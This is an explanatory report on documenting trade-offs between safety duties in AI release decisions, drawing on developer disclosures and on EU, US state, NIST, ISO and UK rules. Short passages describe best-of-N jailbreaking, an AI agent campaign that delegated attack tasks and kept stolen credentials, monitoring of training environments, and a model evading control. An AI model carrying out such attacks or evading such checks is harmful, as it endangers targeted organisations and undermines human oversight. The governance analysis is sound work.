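# Recording trade-offs between conflicting safety obligations in AI release decisions

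## What a release decision record is, and which duties conflict

A release decision is an organisation's choice about whether to make an AI system available, to whom, and on what terms. The organisation may have built the system or bought it to offer to others. Its basic options are to release the system, release it with limits, delay it, or withhold it. The people who decide usually have several safety obligations, which are duties to prevent or limit harm that come from law, a published company policy, a contract or a stated principle. For example, a company may have told the public that it watches for misuse of its model, and told its customers that it keeps none of their conversations. Obligations conflict when no available option meets all of them in full, so at least one has to give way to some extent. A decision record is the document in which the organisation writes down how it resolved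 the conflict.

Release with limits may involve rules about who gets access, which requests the model refuses, or how long the developer keeps users' data. Outsiders can't easily tell a delayed model from a withheld one. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disclosed an unreleased system more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model in that position is delayed if someone has written a revisit condition (a stated event, date or measured value that reopens the decision) and withheld if no one has.

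A decision record covers one release decision. It contains the options, the evidence on each, the objections, the signatures and the rationale, which is the organisation's written reasons for preferring the chosen option. An overridden consideration is a duty or objection that the deciders accepted as relevant but judged to be outweighed. A dissent is an objection by a named or protected person who took part in the review and disagreed with its outcome. A consideration can be overridden without anyone dissenting, so the two need separate entries. Sign-off is when a person with authority approves the decision and accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Residual risk differs from marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists, including from other developers' systems. A model may have a high residual risk and a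 low marginal risk if a rival already sells something just as dangerous. The decision log consists of the records in date order, with their later amendments.

### System cards, risk registers and safety cases

Some of the documents developers already publish about their models could be mistaken for decision records. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the pre-deployment evaluations, an overall risk rating, the form of release the company chose and a short reason for that choice. But a system card can be complete without listing the options the developer rejected or the colleagues who objected. Anthropic's Risk Reports, a separate series on the risk from all its deployed models, are closer to decision records. The February 2026 report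 has a section on the benefits of the company's work and another headed in part "risk-benefit determination", but it covers a whole range of models at one date, whereas a decision record covers a single release.

A risk register is a list of risks, usually with an owner, an estimate of likelihood and severity, and a treatment for each. Because each risk has its own row, the register tends to hide conflicts between treatments. Suppose row 12 covers leaks of customer data, treated by deleting everything immediately, and row 30 covers misuse across many sessions, treated by analysing a month of traffic. Each treatment looks reasonable on its own, so a reader could easily miss that the company cannot do both.

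A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic had a close relative of it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. Under the version in force in early February 2026, a model that crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" setting out the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Such an argument supports one conclusion. It may well happen that two options are both safe enough by its standard, and then the reasons for choosing between them have to go somewhere else, which is the decision record. (The term has also acquired an unrelated sense. In an Anthropic monitoring product described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue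 AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), a "Safety Case" is an alert about suspected misuse.)

### Duties, money and facts

Records of difficult releases often fail to separate conflicts between two safety obligations, conflicts between safety and revenue or speed, and disagreements about facts. Each needs a different response. When two safety obligations conflict, the deciders have to rank them or say how much they may relax each one. When safety conflicts with revenue or a launch date, the deciders first have to establish whether the organisation may trade one for the other at all, since a law or its own policy may forbid it. If it may, someone with authority has to take responsibility for what is given up. A disagreement about facts calls for a measurement or, failing that, a stated assumption and a condition for revisiting the decision.

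Commercial considerations are the easiest to disguise. Anthropic was unusually open about them in August 2026, when it discussed a new rule requiring business customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days of data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reproduced a passage from the company's Risk Report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. A promise to retain no data is both a duty to customers and a selling point. If the record lists only "privacy" as the reason against retention, later readers can't tell which of the two counted for more.

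Disagreements about facts can exist within a single company and can surface months later. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out the research threshold for its newest model now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that year it raised two risk ratings from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company revised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February because the original report had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk (the risk from the model's own conduct), citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. No duty had changed in either case. Anyone who wants to know which earlier releases relied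 on the old ratings needs records that kept the risk estimate separate from how the duties were weighed.

### Misuse monitoring against data privacy

The best documented of the recurring conflicts between duties concerns zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's outputs. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic added a goal on the subject to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. According to the goal's text, preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), zero retention gave customers confidence that sensitive information was safe, but offering it to everyone would greatly hamper the detection of misuse. Anthropic committed to writing a comprehensive internal report on how changes to retention policies could improve its safeguards, and within six weeks of finishing it either publishing a new goal or announcing that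 there would be none.

Anthropic met the terms. Staff completed the report and sent it to the company's leadership on 29 March, ahead of the 1 April target, and Anthropic noted the completed goal on its policy page on 2 April. On 5 May it announced that it would set no new goal. Anthropic (2026) explained in its roadmap that a major project on retention for certain future models was already under way and that a separate deadline would not help. This is good practice as a dated log of commitments, and few companies could be held to such an exact timetable. However, the published explanation covers the usefulness of a deadline, while the trade-off between privacy and detection was addressed in the internal report.

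The rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) took effect on 9 June. Under it, the company would keep prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Its reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each looks minor on its own. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access.

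OpenAI disputed the need for this. In August it previewed a system that, according to Axios, would send it a narrow safety signal while the underlying data stayed on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controlled. OpenAI's head of product policy also said that risks often emerge only over multiple interactions. Both companies therefore accepted that someone must analyse traffic over time. They disagreed about whether the developer had to hold readable data to do it, which is an engineering question that ranking privacy against safety would not settle.

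On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a design that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. An early version followed in late November. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remained, that software would make occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data, and that both parties would receive alerts but only the customer could open the related material. The new option removed most of the conflict, but some remains when the misuse comes from the customer organisation itself, because the customer decides what to do about the alert and Anthropic has no transcript to check.

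The transition needs its own entry. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers were to have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so by its own reasoning it accepted weaker detection for those customers in the meantime. According to Help Net Security, the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screened requests one at a time. The same article gives an example of what such screening can miss: an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A decision record for the interim arrangement would have to give its start date, the customers it covered, the screening that remained and the condition that ended it.

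### Access for defenders against denial to attackers

A security engineer looking for flaws in her own company's software asks a model many of the same questions as an attacker, so blocking those questions to stop attackers also denies her help. Anthropic responded to this conflict in June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and made it available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, a programme through which companies test Anthropic's models against their own systems.

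In plans from October 2024, Anthropic had already proposed to judge such partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, and to treat this vetting as a substitute for the safeguards it relaxed. Splitting the release shifts the conflict to who gets on the partner list. A hospital's security team that isn't on the list gets the blocked model, while an attacker who steals a partner's credentials may get the model with relaxed safeguards. The record should cover both groups and the criteria used to select partners.

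### Publishing results against spreading hazardous detail

Outsiders can judge a release only if the developer publishes its test results, but some of those results may help an attacker. In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as publishing key information on the evaluation and deployment of its models without the sensitive details. One way to carry out such a compromise is to redact the public version, as Anthropic does with its roadmap. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company's risk reporting, receive the full text.

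Anthropic's reasons for the redactions included protecting sensitive intellectual property and not revealing too much about its current defences to threat actors. Keeping defences from attackers is a safety obligation. Protecting intellectual property is mostly a commercial interest, though model secrets can also matter for security. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to a redacted paragraph unless the redaction is labelled.

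### Protecting teenagers against adults' privacy and freedom

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that some of the company's principles conflict. He named the privacy of conversations with AI, the freedom of adults to use the tools as they wish within broad bounds, and the protection of teenagers. For teenagers, he put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing, though adults could ask for flirtation or creative writing about suicide within limits. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

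The ranking applies to teenagers, but it also affects adults' privacy, because OpenAI first has to tell the two apart. It would estimate age from how people used the product, treat doubtful cases as under 18, and in some cases or countries ask for identification. Altman called this a "privacy compromise for adults" and judged it worth making. By late 2026, adults wrongly classified as under 18 could appeal through an outside firm, Persona, which might require a live image of the face, an identity document or both, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟* explained. Persona deletes the images within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI.

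The statement is a better rationale than most. It lists the duties in order of priority, identifies the one that gave way, and has a named author. It doesn't include an estimate of how many adults the system would misjudge, any alternative that OpenAI rejected, or a condition for revisiting the decision. The experts the company consulted are also anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them disagreed.

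The missing estimates mattered. OpenAI announced a fuller product, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026, and Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated it an unacceptable risk in October after more than 4,000 test prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering any parental alerts. In a separate test, described in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, they sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. The Institute belongs to an advocacy group, and a week of use gives an age-prediction system less history than a real account would, but a plain statement of age is about as strong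 a signal as the system will get. Someone who agrees entirely with Altman's ranking could still conclude that the product did not carry it out.

### Fixing quickly against testing fully

Delaying a safety fix leaves users exposed to the fault, but releasing it without testing may break a protection that worked. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and found that some protections were worse with the new mode. It did not claim that OpenAI had hurried, so its findings show that an update can weaken protections without establishing the cause.

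Anthropic faced the same choice in training, before any release. It had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards, and spent several weeks building a monitor for them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training then resumed with the new checks, but some environments stayed paused, either until someone could review them by hand or until the monitor was improved. Dividing the fix by risk avoids a single choice between now and later, but the record then has to list several dates and conditions instead of one.

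### What a later reader must be able to find out

Cloud provider Amazon Web Services has short guidance on the matter. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* recommends a matrix of the criteria that pull against each other, and a written entry with the final thresholds, the conflicts and the justification for each trade-off. It also advises teams to reconsider their thresholds when criteria conflict. That is reasonable, but a record with only the final thresholds would then conceal that the bar had moved. Somebody who was not in the room, and has nothing but the record, should be able to answer these questions:

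1. What did the organisation release, delay or withhold, in what form, for whom and from what date?
2. Which other options did the deciders consider, and why did they reject each one?
3. Which safety obligations applied, where did each come from, and which of them does the chosen option fail to meet in full?
4. How large is the shortfall, and who bears it?
5. What were the thresholds before the conflict came to light, and what are they now?
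6. Did revenue or a launch date count as a reason, and how much?
7. Which facts did the decision depend on, what was the evidence at the time, and how sure of it were the deciders?
8. What residual risk did they accept, and how much of it is marginal risk?
9. Who signed, who dissented, and on what grounds?
10. What did the organisation remove from this copy, for which reason, and who can read the full text?
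11. What event, date or measured value reopens the decision, and has it occurred?

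## What laws and standards require in writing

Several laws and standards require or encourage AI developers to document their releases. Nearly all cover tests and safeguards, fewer cover the reasons for releasing, and almost none cover rejected options or overruled objections. A company can therefore comply with every statute discussed here and still be unable to explain, a year later, why it put one safety obligation ahead of another.

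### The European ethics guidelines of 2019

The idea that developers should document their trade-offs predates the current laws. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines for AI with seven requirements, including privacy, human oversight and technical robustness. The group expected these requirements to conflict and advised developers to identify the interests involved, acknowledge the trade-off openly, judge it by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the decision with reasons. Whoever made the decision had to be accountable for it and keep reviewing it. If no trade-off was ethically acceptable, the developer was not to proceed with the system in that form.

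The guidelines were voluntary, and the group did not specify a format, a reader or a retention period. They are still useful for comparison with the later texts. Lawmakers readily required documentation but were much slower to require reasons.

### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

Annex IV of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists the technical documentation that a provider must draw up before putting a high-risk AI system on the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A general chatbot model isn't automatically high-risk, so the annex mostly concerns companies that build a specific product, sometimes on another developer's model.

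Point 2(b) of the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe its key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them, and "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. If the maker of a recruitment tool picks a simpler and slightly less accurate model because human reviewers can check its scores, that trade-off between accuracy and oversight belongs in the technical documentation. A decision to delay the launch by two months probably doesn't, because a delay is not a technical solution. Nor would a conflict with a promise made in a customer contract, unless it also affected one of the Act's requirements.

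A second limit of the wording is that the provider must give a rationale for its key design choices, but only "the decisions" for trade-offs. Any large trade-off is also a key design choice, so a careful provider would give reasons for both, but a less careful one could write only that it chose option B and argue that it had complied. The annex does not require a list of rejected options. Point 2(g) requires the responsible persons to date and sign the test reports, but nobody has to sign the trade-off decisions.

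According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The passages quoted here come from the Act as adopted in 2024, so a provider compiling its file now should work from the consolidated text. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a guide to compiling and keeping the file, *Technical documentation guideline*. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and make it available to national authorities (Article 18 of the 2024 text), but the public has no right to see it.

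### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models if those models carry systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2027 as the date for models already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although adherence isn't conclusive evidence of it.

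The Safety and Security chapter has two main documents. The Framework contains the developer's general rules for assessing and accepting risk. The Model Report applies those rules to a particular model, and the developer must give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.2 is headed "Reasons for proceeding" and has three parts:

1. a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
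2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
3. a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision.

This is the closest thing to a decision record in any of the binding or semi-binding texts. The second part sets conditions for revisiting the decision, and if one of them occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report. A serious incident, a near miss or a material change in the model's capabilities can also require an update. For its most capable models, the developer must in any case send an updated version at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with an accepted reference model. Each update needs a version number, a date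 and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed.

The timing rules show how much weight the drafters gave to reasons. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version may omit the test results, but it must include the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

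Measure 7.2 requires the developer to show that the risk of the chosen release is acceptable, but not to compare it with other releases that may also be acceptable. For example, a company might be able to detect misuse either by storing prompts for 30 days or by running its monitoring on the customer's servers. If both methods reduce the risk enough, the company can justify storing prompts without mentioning the alternative or the privacy its customers gave up. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so a decision to delay or withhold a model doesn't trigger one, although the reasons for that decision may be just as instructive.

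Some conflicts do appear elsewhere in the documents. The developer must describe the limitations of each safety measure, and the Code's example is a conflict between two measures, since training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A developer that departs from the listed security measures must justify its alternatives. At least once a year after the model's release, the developer must also assess its Framework and record each failure to follow it, with reasons. A company that relaxed one of its own rules to satisfy another would have to report this in that assessment, possibly months after the release.

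The retention rules cover the reasons behind a decision less fully than the reporting rules do. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep documentation on serious incidents for at least five years. Measure 10.1 also requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but this duty is in a later paragraph that sets no retention period. Signatories don't have to store the information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company could therefore comply with emails and meeting notes, provided that someone could still find them, even though a committee's reasoning is hard to reconstruct from old emails.

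The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove material from the summary to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require them to say which reason applies to each removal.

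### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA policy archive, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the documentation duties apply to large frontier developers.

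A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The company must therefore have a process for release decisions and describe it in advance, but this requirement doesn't oblige it to publish what happened when it used the process.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time each new model is released. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much third parties took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card. The report also covers the model's intended uses and general restrictions. The statute does not require the developer to explain why it chose this form of release over a narrower one.

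A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The old version would already be public, so anyone could compare the two and see whether a threshold had changed. The rule covers only thresholds written into the framework, so a team can still relax an internal threshold without telling anyone.

Developers may also redact parts of the required documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is better than the European rule for summaries, since a reader should be able to tell a trade secret from a security measure. But the five-year rule covers only information that the developer wrote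 into the document and then removed, so it doesn't preserve an objection that never made it into the draft.

SB 53 also covers only part of what a release decision usually involves. It defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous misconduct such as a cyberattack, or a model evading control. Customers' privacy and most harms to individual teenagers fall outside the definition. A company that gives up some privacy to detect bioweapon requests therefore documents the bioweapon risk but can omit the loss of privacy.

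Under the definition, developers need not count information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source, such as a textbook, other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). They can't cite this exclusion in a decision record on the grounds that another company's model already provides the information, though that may be a reasonable point about marginal risk.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Code's Model Report has no equivalent for models that a company keeps to itself. The state can therefore learn about a model that a company uses internally but has not released, although the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

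Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A dated record of what the company knew at the time would be good evidence for that defence, which may be the strongest practical reason in the statute for keeping one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted two versions of its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

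The first version of New York's RAISE Act had stricter record-keeping rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), large developers had to keep documentation on their safety protocol for five years and make unredacted versions available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. They also had to pay for an annual independent audit, publish a redacted summary report and keep that report for the life of the model plus five years. The bill text from the New York State Senate then repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one. The audit requirement was dropped, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists New York and California among the states that don't require an annual third-party audit.

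New York's amended RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it borrows California's two classes of developer. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to prepare to review the framework at least once a year. Compliance staff should take the redaction and retention rules from the new Article 44-B itself, because many summaries still in circulation describe the repealed version.

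These requirements could change. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, which might specify the documentation more closely. But President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regarded the New York and California laws as likely targets.

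### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and annual audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, so in 2027 companies would mainly have to give the state a disclosure statement and follow the whistleblower rules.

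Illinois requires the same kinds of documents as California. Developers must produce a framework, transparency reports before releasing new or substantially modified models, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use, which go to the state's emergency management agency. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must also report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

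Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for how companies report, keep and publish the results. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from signature.

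A compliance audit's value for trade-offs depends on what the company has promised to write down, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with its framework. If the framework requires a record of the rejected options for every release decision, the auditor can ask for those records and report any that are missing. If it contains only a general commitment to weigh risks carefully, the auditor has little to check. A company that wants credit for good records should therefore require them in its framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has a section on record keeping.

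### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the 2024 companion profile on generative AI by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, makes clear that the framework is voluntary for everyone. Under the framework, organisations should make an early go or no-go judgment once they understand a system's context, and later determine whether development or deployment should proceed. They should also document the residual risks to the system's buyers and users. When desirable properties such as privacy and accuracy conflict, the framework treats measurement as a traceable basis for choosing between them.

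The profile, also known as NIST AI 600-1, is more specific. In action MG-1.3-001, NIST tells organisations to "Document trade-offs, decision processes, and relevant measurement and feedback results", and gives model release as an example. It suggests considering different approaches, such as releasing in stages. This is the most direct reference to recording release trade-offs in any of the texts discussed here.

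However, the action applies only to "risks that do not surpass organizational risk tolerance", a restriction that people who quote it tend to drop. If a risk exceeds the tolerance, the organisation should mitigate, transfer or avoid it. This makes sense as risk management, but the hardest conflicts are often over risks near or above that tolerance. Suppose a company finds that a model's ability to write exploits exceeds its tolerance, and that withholding the model would leave hospitals without a useful defensive tool. It might respond by raising the tolerance. The risk would then be within bounds, and the company could document the remaining trade-offs while omitting the one between exploit risk and hospital defence, which decided the release.

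NIST also lists the action under only one generative AI risk, information security. There is no good reason to exclude other conflicts, such as those over content harmful to children, especially since the recommendation is voluntary. Under another action, MS-4.2-005, organisations should verify and document that they considered public feedback from structured exercises, such as focus groups and red-teaming, in their go or no-go decisions. This at least preserves evidence that somebody raised a problem, although a company could record the feedback without recording why it went ahead anyway.

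### ISO/IEC 42001 and the UK guidance on trade-offs

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for the management systems organisations use to run their AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but customers can require it by contract, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and have designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risks. It must also produce a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies including or excluding each one. Justifying exclusions goes a small way towards recording what an organisation decided against, but it covers only controls, so a company could explain why it left one out without explaining why it released a model. The organisation decides how long to keep its impact assessments.

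The most demanding text on recording reasons is the guidance on AI and data protection that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a privacy regulator, first published in July 2020. It covers conflicts such as privacy against statistical accuracy, where more data would improve a system's predictions but intrude further on the people the data describes. The regulator advises organisations that process personal data to document how they resolve these conflicts well enough for an auditor to check. They should record how they considered the risks to individuals, how they identified and assessed the trade-offs, why they adopted or rejected particular technical approaches, which criteria they used to set priorities, and how the result fits their risk appetite. If they can't find an appropriate balance between data protection requirements, they should be ready to halt deployment.

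The guidance isn't a statute, so the regulator couldn't fine a company just for ignoring it. But data protection law requires organisations to show that they comply, and following the guidance makes this much easier. The impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk processing is the obvious place for these entries. The guidance sets no general retention period for them.

### Outcomes, reasons and losing considerations

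Suppose a developer decides to store prompts for 30 days to detect misuse, although it had offered some customers zero retention. It rejected monitoring on the customers' own servers because the software wasn't ready. One of its privacy engineers objected.

In California, the developer would publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment and any general conditions on use. It would not have to mention the earlier offer or the alternative. New York and Illinois follow the same model, but in Illinois an auditor would also check compliance with the framework. Under the Code, the developer would tell the AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable with monitoring in place and what could undermine that judgment. It would not have to mention the loss of privacy. To follow the UK guidance, the developer would also have to explain why it rejected monitoring on the customers' servers and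 why it put detection ahead of privacy.

The three state laws mainly ensure that the outcome of a release decision and the evidence for it are recorded. The Code requires reasons, and Annex IV requires them for design choices. Only the UK guidance clearly covers rejected options, and only technical approaches in the handling of personal data. None of these documents guarantees that an engineer's objection will be recorded. SB 53, SB 315 and the Code protect staff who report dangers, but those protections don't require the objection itself to be recorded.

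A company that has signed the Code could close most of the gap by expanding its answer to Measure 7.2 to include the options it rejected and the duties it gave lower priority. But the AI Office would then receive all of this unredacted, so some companies will prefer to keep a separate internal record that refers to the Model Report. Ten years from the model's release is a sensible minimum for keeping that record, because the evaluations it relies on must be kept that long.

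| Text | Who is covered, and since when | Written content | Trade-offs or reasons | Who may read it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines | AI developers, voluntarily, since April 2019 | Decisions on trade-offs | Both | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical file on design, tests, risks and changes | Rationale for key design choices; decisions on technical trade-offs | National authorities | 10 years |
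| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk; published July 2025 | Framework and Model Report | Reasons for proceeding, and conditions that would undermine them | AI Office; the public in summary, where necessary | 10 years for core technical documents, 5 for incidents; no separate period for key decisions |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones, since January 2026 | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | Reasons for redactions and for changes to the framework | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | 5 years for redacted information |
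| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mostly large ones, from January 2027 | Framework and transparency report | Close to California | The public; state regulators | Periods in the 2025 version repealed; new Article 44-B applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an annual audit | Audit of compliance | The public; state agencies; the auditor | Specific rules for audit results |
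| NIST framework and AI 600-1 | Any organisation, voluntarily, since 2023 and 2024 | Go or no-go decision, residual risks, risk responses | Trade-offs and decision processes, for risks within tolerance | Not specified | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it, since December 2023 | Risk assessment, treatment plan, impact assessment | Reasons for including or excluding controls | Management and certification auditors | Set by the organisation |
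| UK guidance on AI and data protection | Organisations processing personal data, since July 2020 | Assessment of trade-offs and the final decision | Both, including why the organisation rejected an approach | The regulator and auditors | No general period |

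## Setting out the obligations, options and evidence before the decision

Since almost no law requires a list of rejected options, an organisation that wants one has to design its own form. The first half of a decision record covers what people knew and what they could have chosen, and someone should finish it before the decision meeting. A workable order is:

1. Fix the exact model version and the planned deployment.
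2. List each safety obligation with its source.
3. Mark each obligation as an absolute bar or as a duty that may be weighed.
4. List at least three real options, including delay and restricted access.
5. Enter the evidence for each option, with its uncertainty and its supplier.
6. Date the entry and lock it.

No law or standard prescribes this sequence. Much of it comes from earlier attempts to document design decisions, many of which petered out.

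### The model and its deployment

The first field should give the model's version identifier, the active safeguards, the tools the model can use, the customers and countries, and the start date. A product name isn't specific enough, because a developer can retrain the model or change its filters without renaming it. The tools should be listed because test results for a model without internet access are weak evidence about the same model with it.

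The entry should also state what an approval would not cover. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) warns that readers tend to take "released" to mean cleared for any use. In one of the paper's invented examples, a campaign team asks to publish an image on its own web page and in paid social media. The reviewers allow only the web page, in three countries, for six months, and the record lists paid social media among the uses they have not cleared. An AI developer could likewise note that its approval of a chat product doesn't cover an agent with access to customers' files.

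Brandes also asks why the matter wasn't already settled. If an agreed rule plainly decides it, an ordinary log entry is enough, so the full procedure is used only for cases that need it.

### Bars and weighable duties

An absolute bar excludes every option that breaches it, while a weighable duty can partly give way to something more important. The source of a duty usually determines which kind it is. A statutory duty to publish a report before release leaves decision-makers no discretion, whereas a promise of reasonable efforts leaves them some. A few duties need two rows because they combine both kinds. If a contract requires appropriate security and at least encryption, the encryption requirement is an absolute bar and the rest is weighable.

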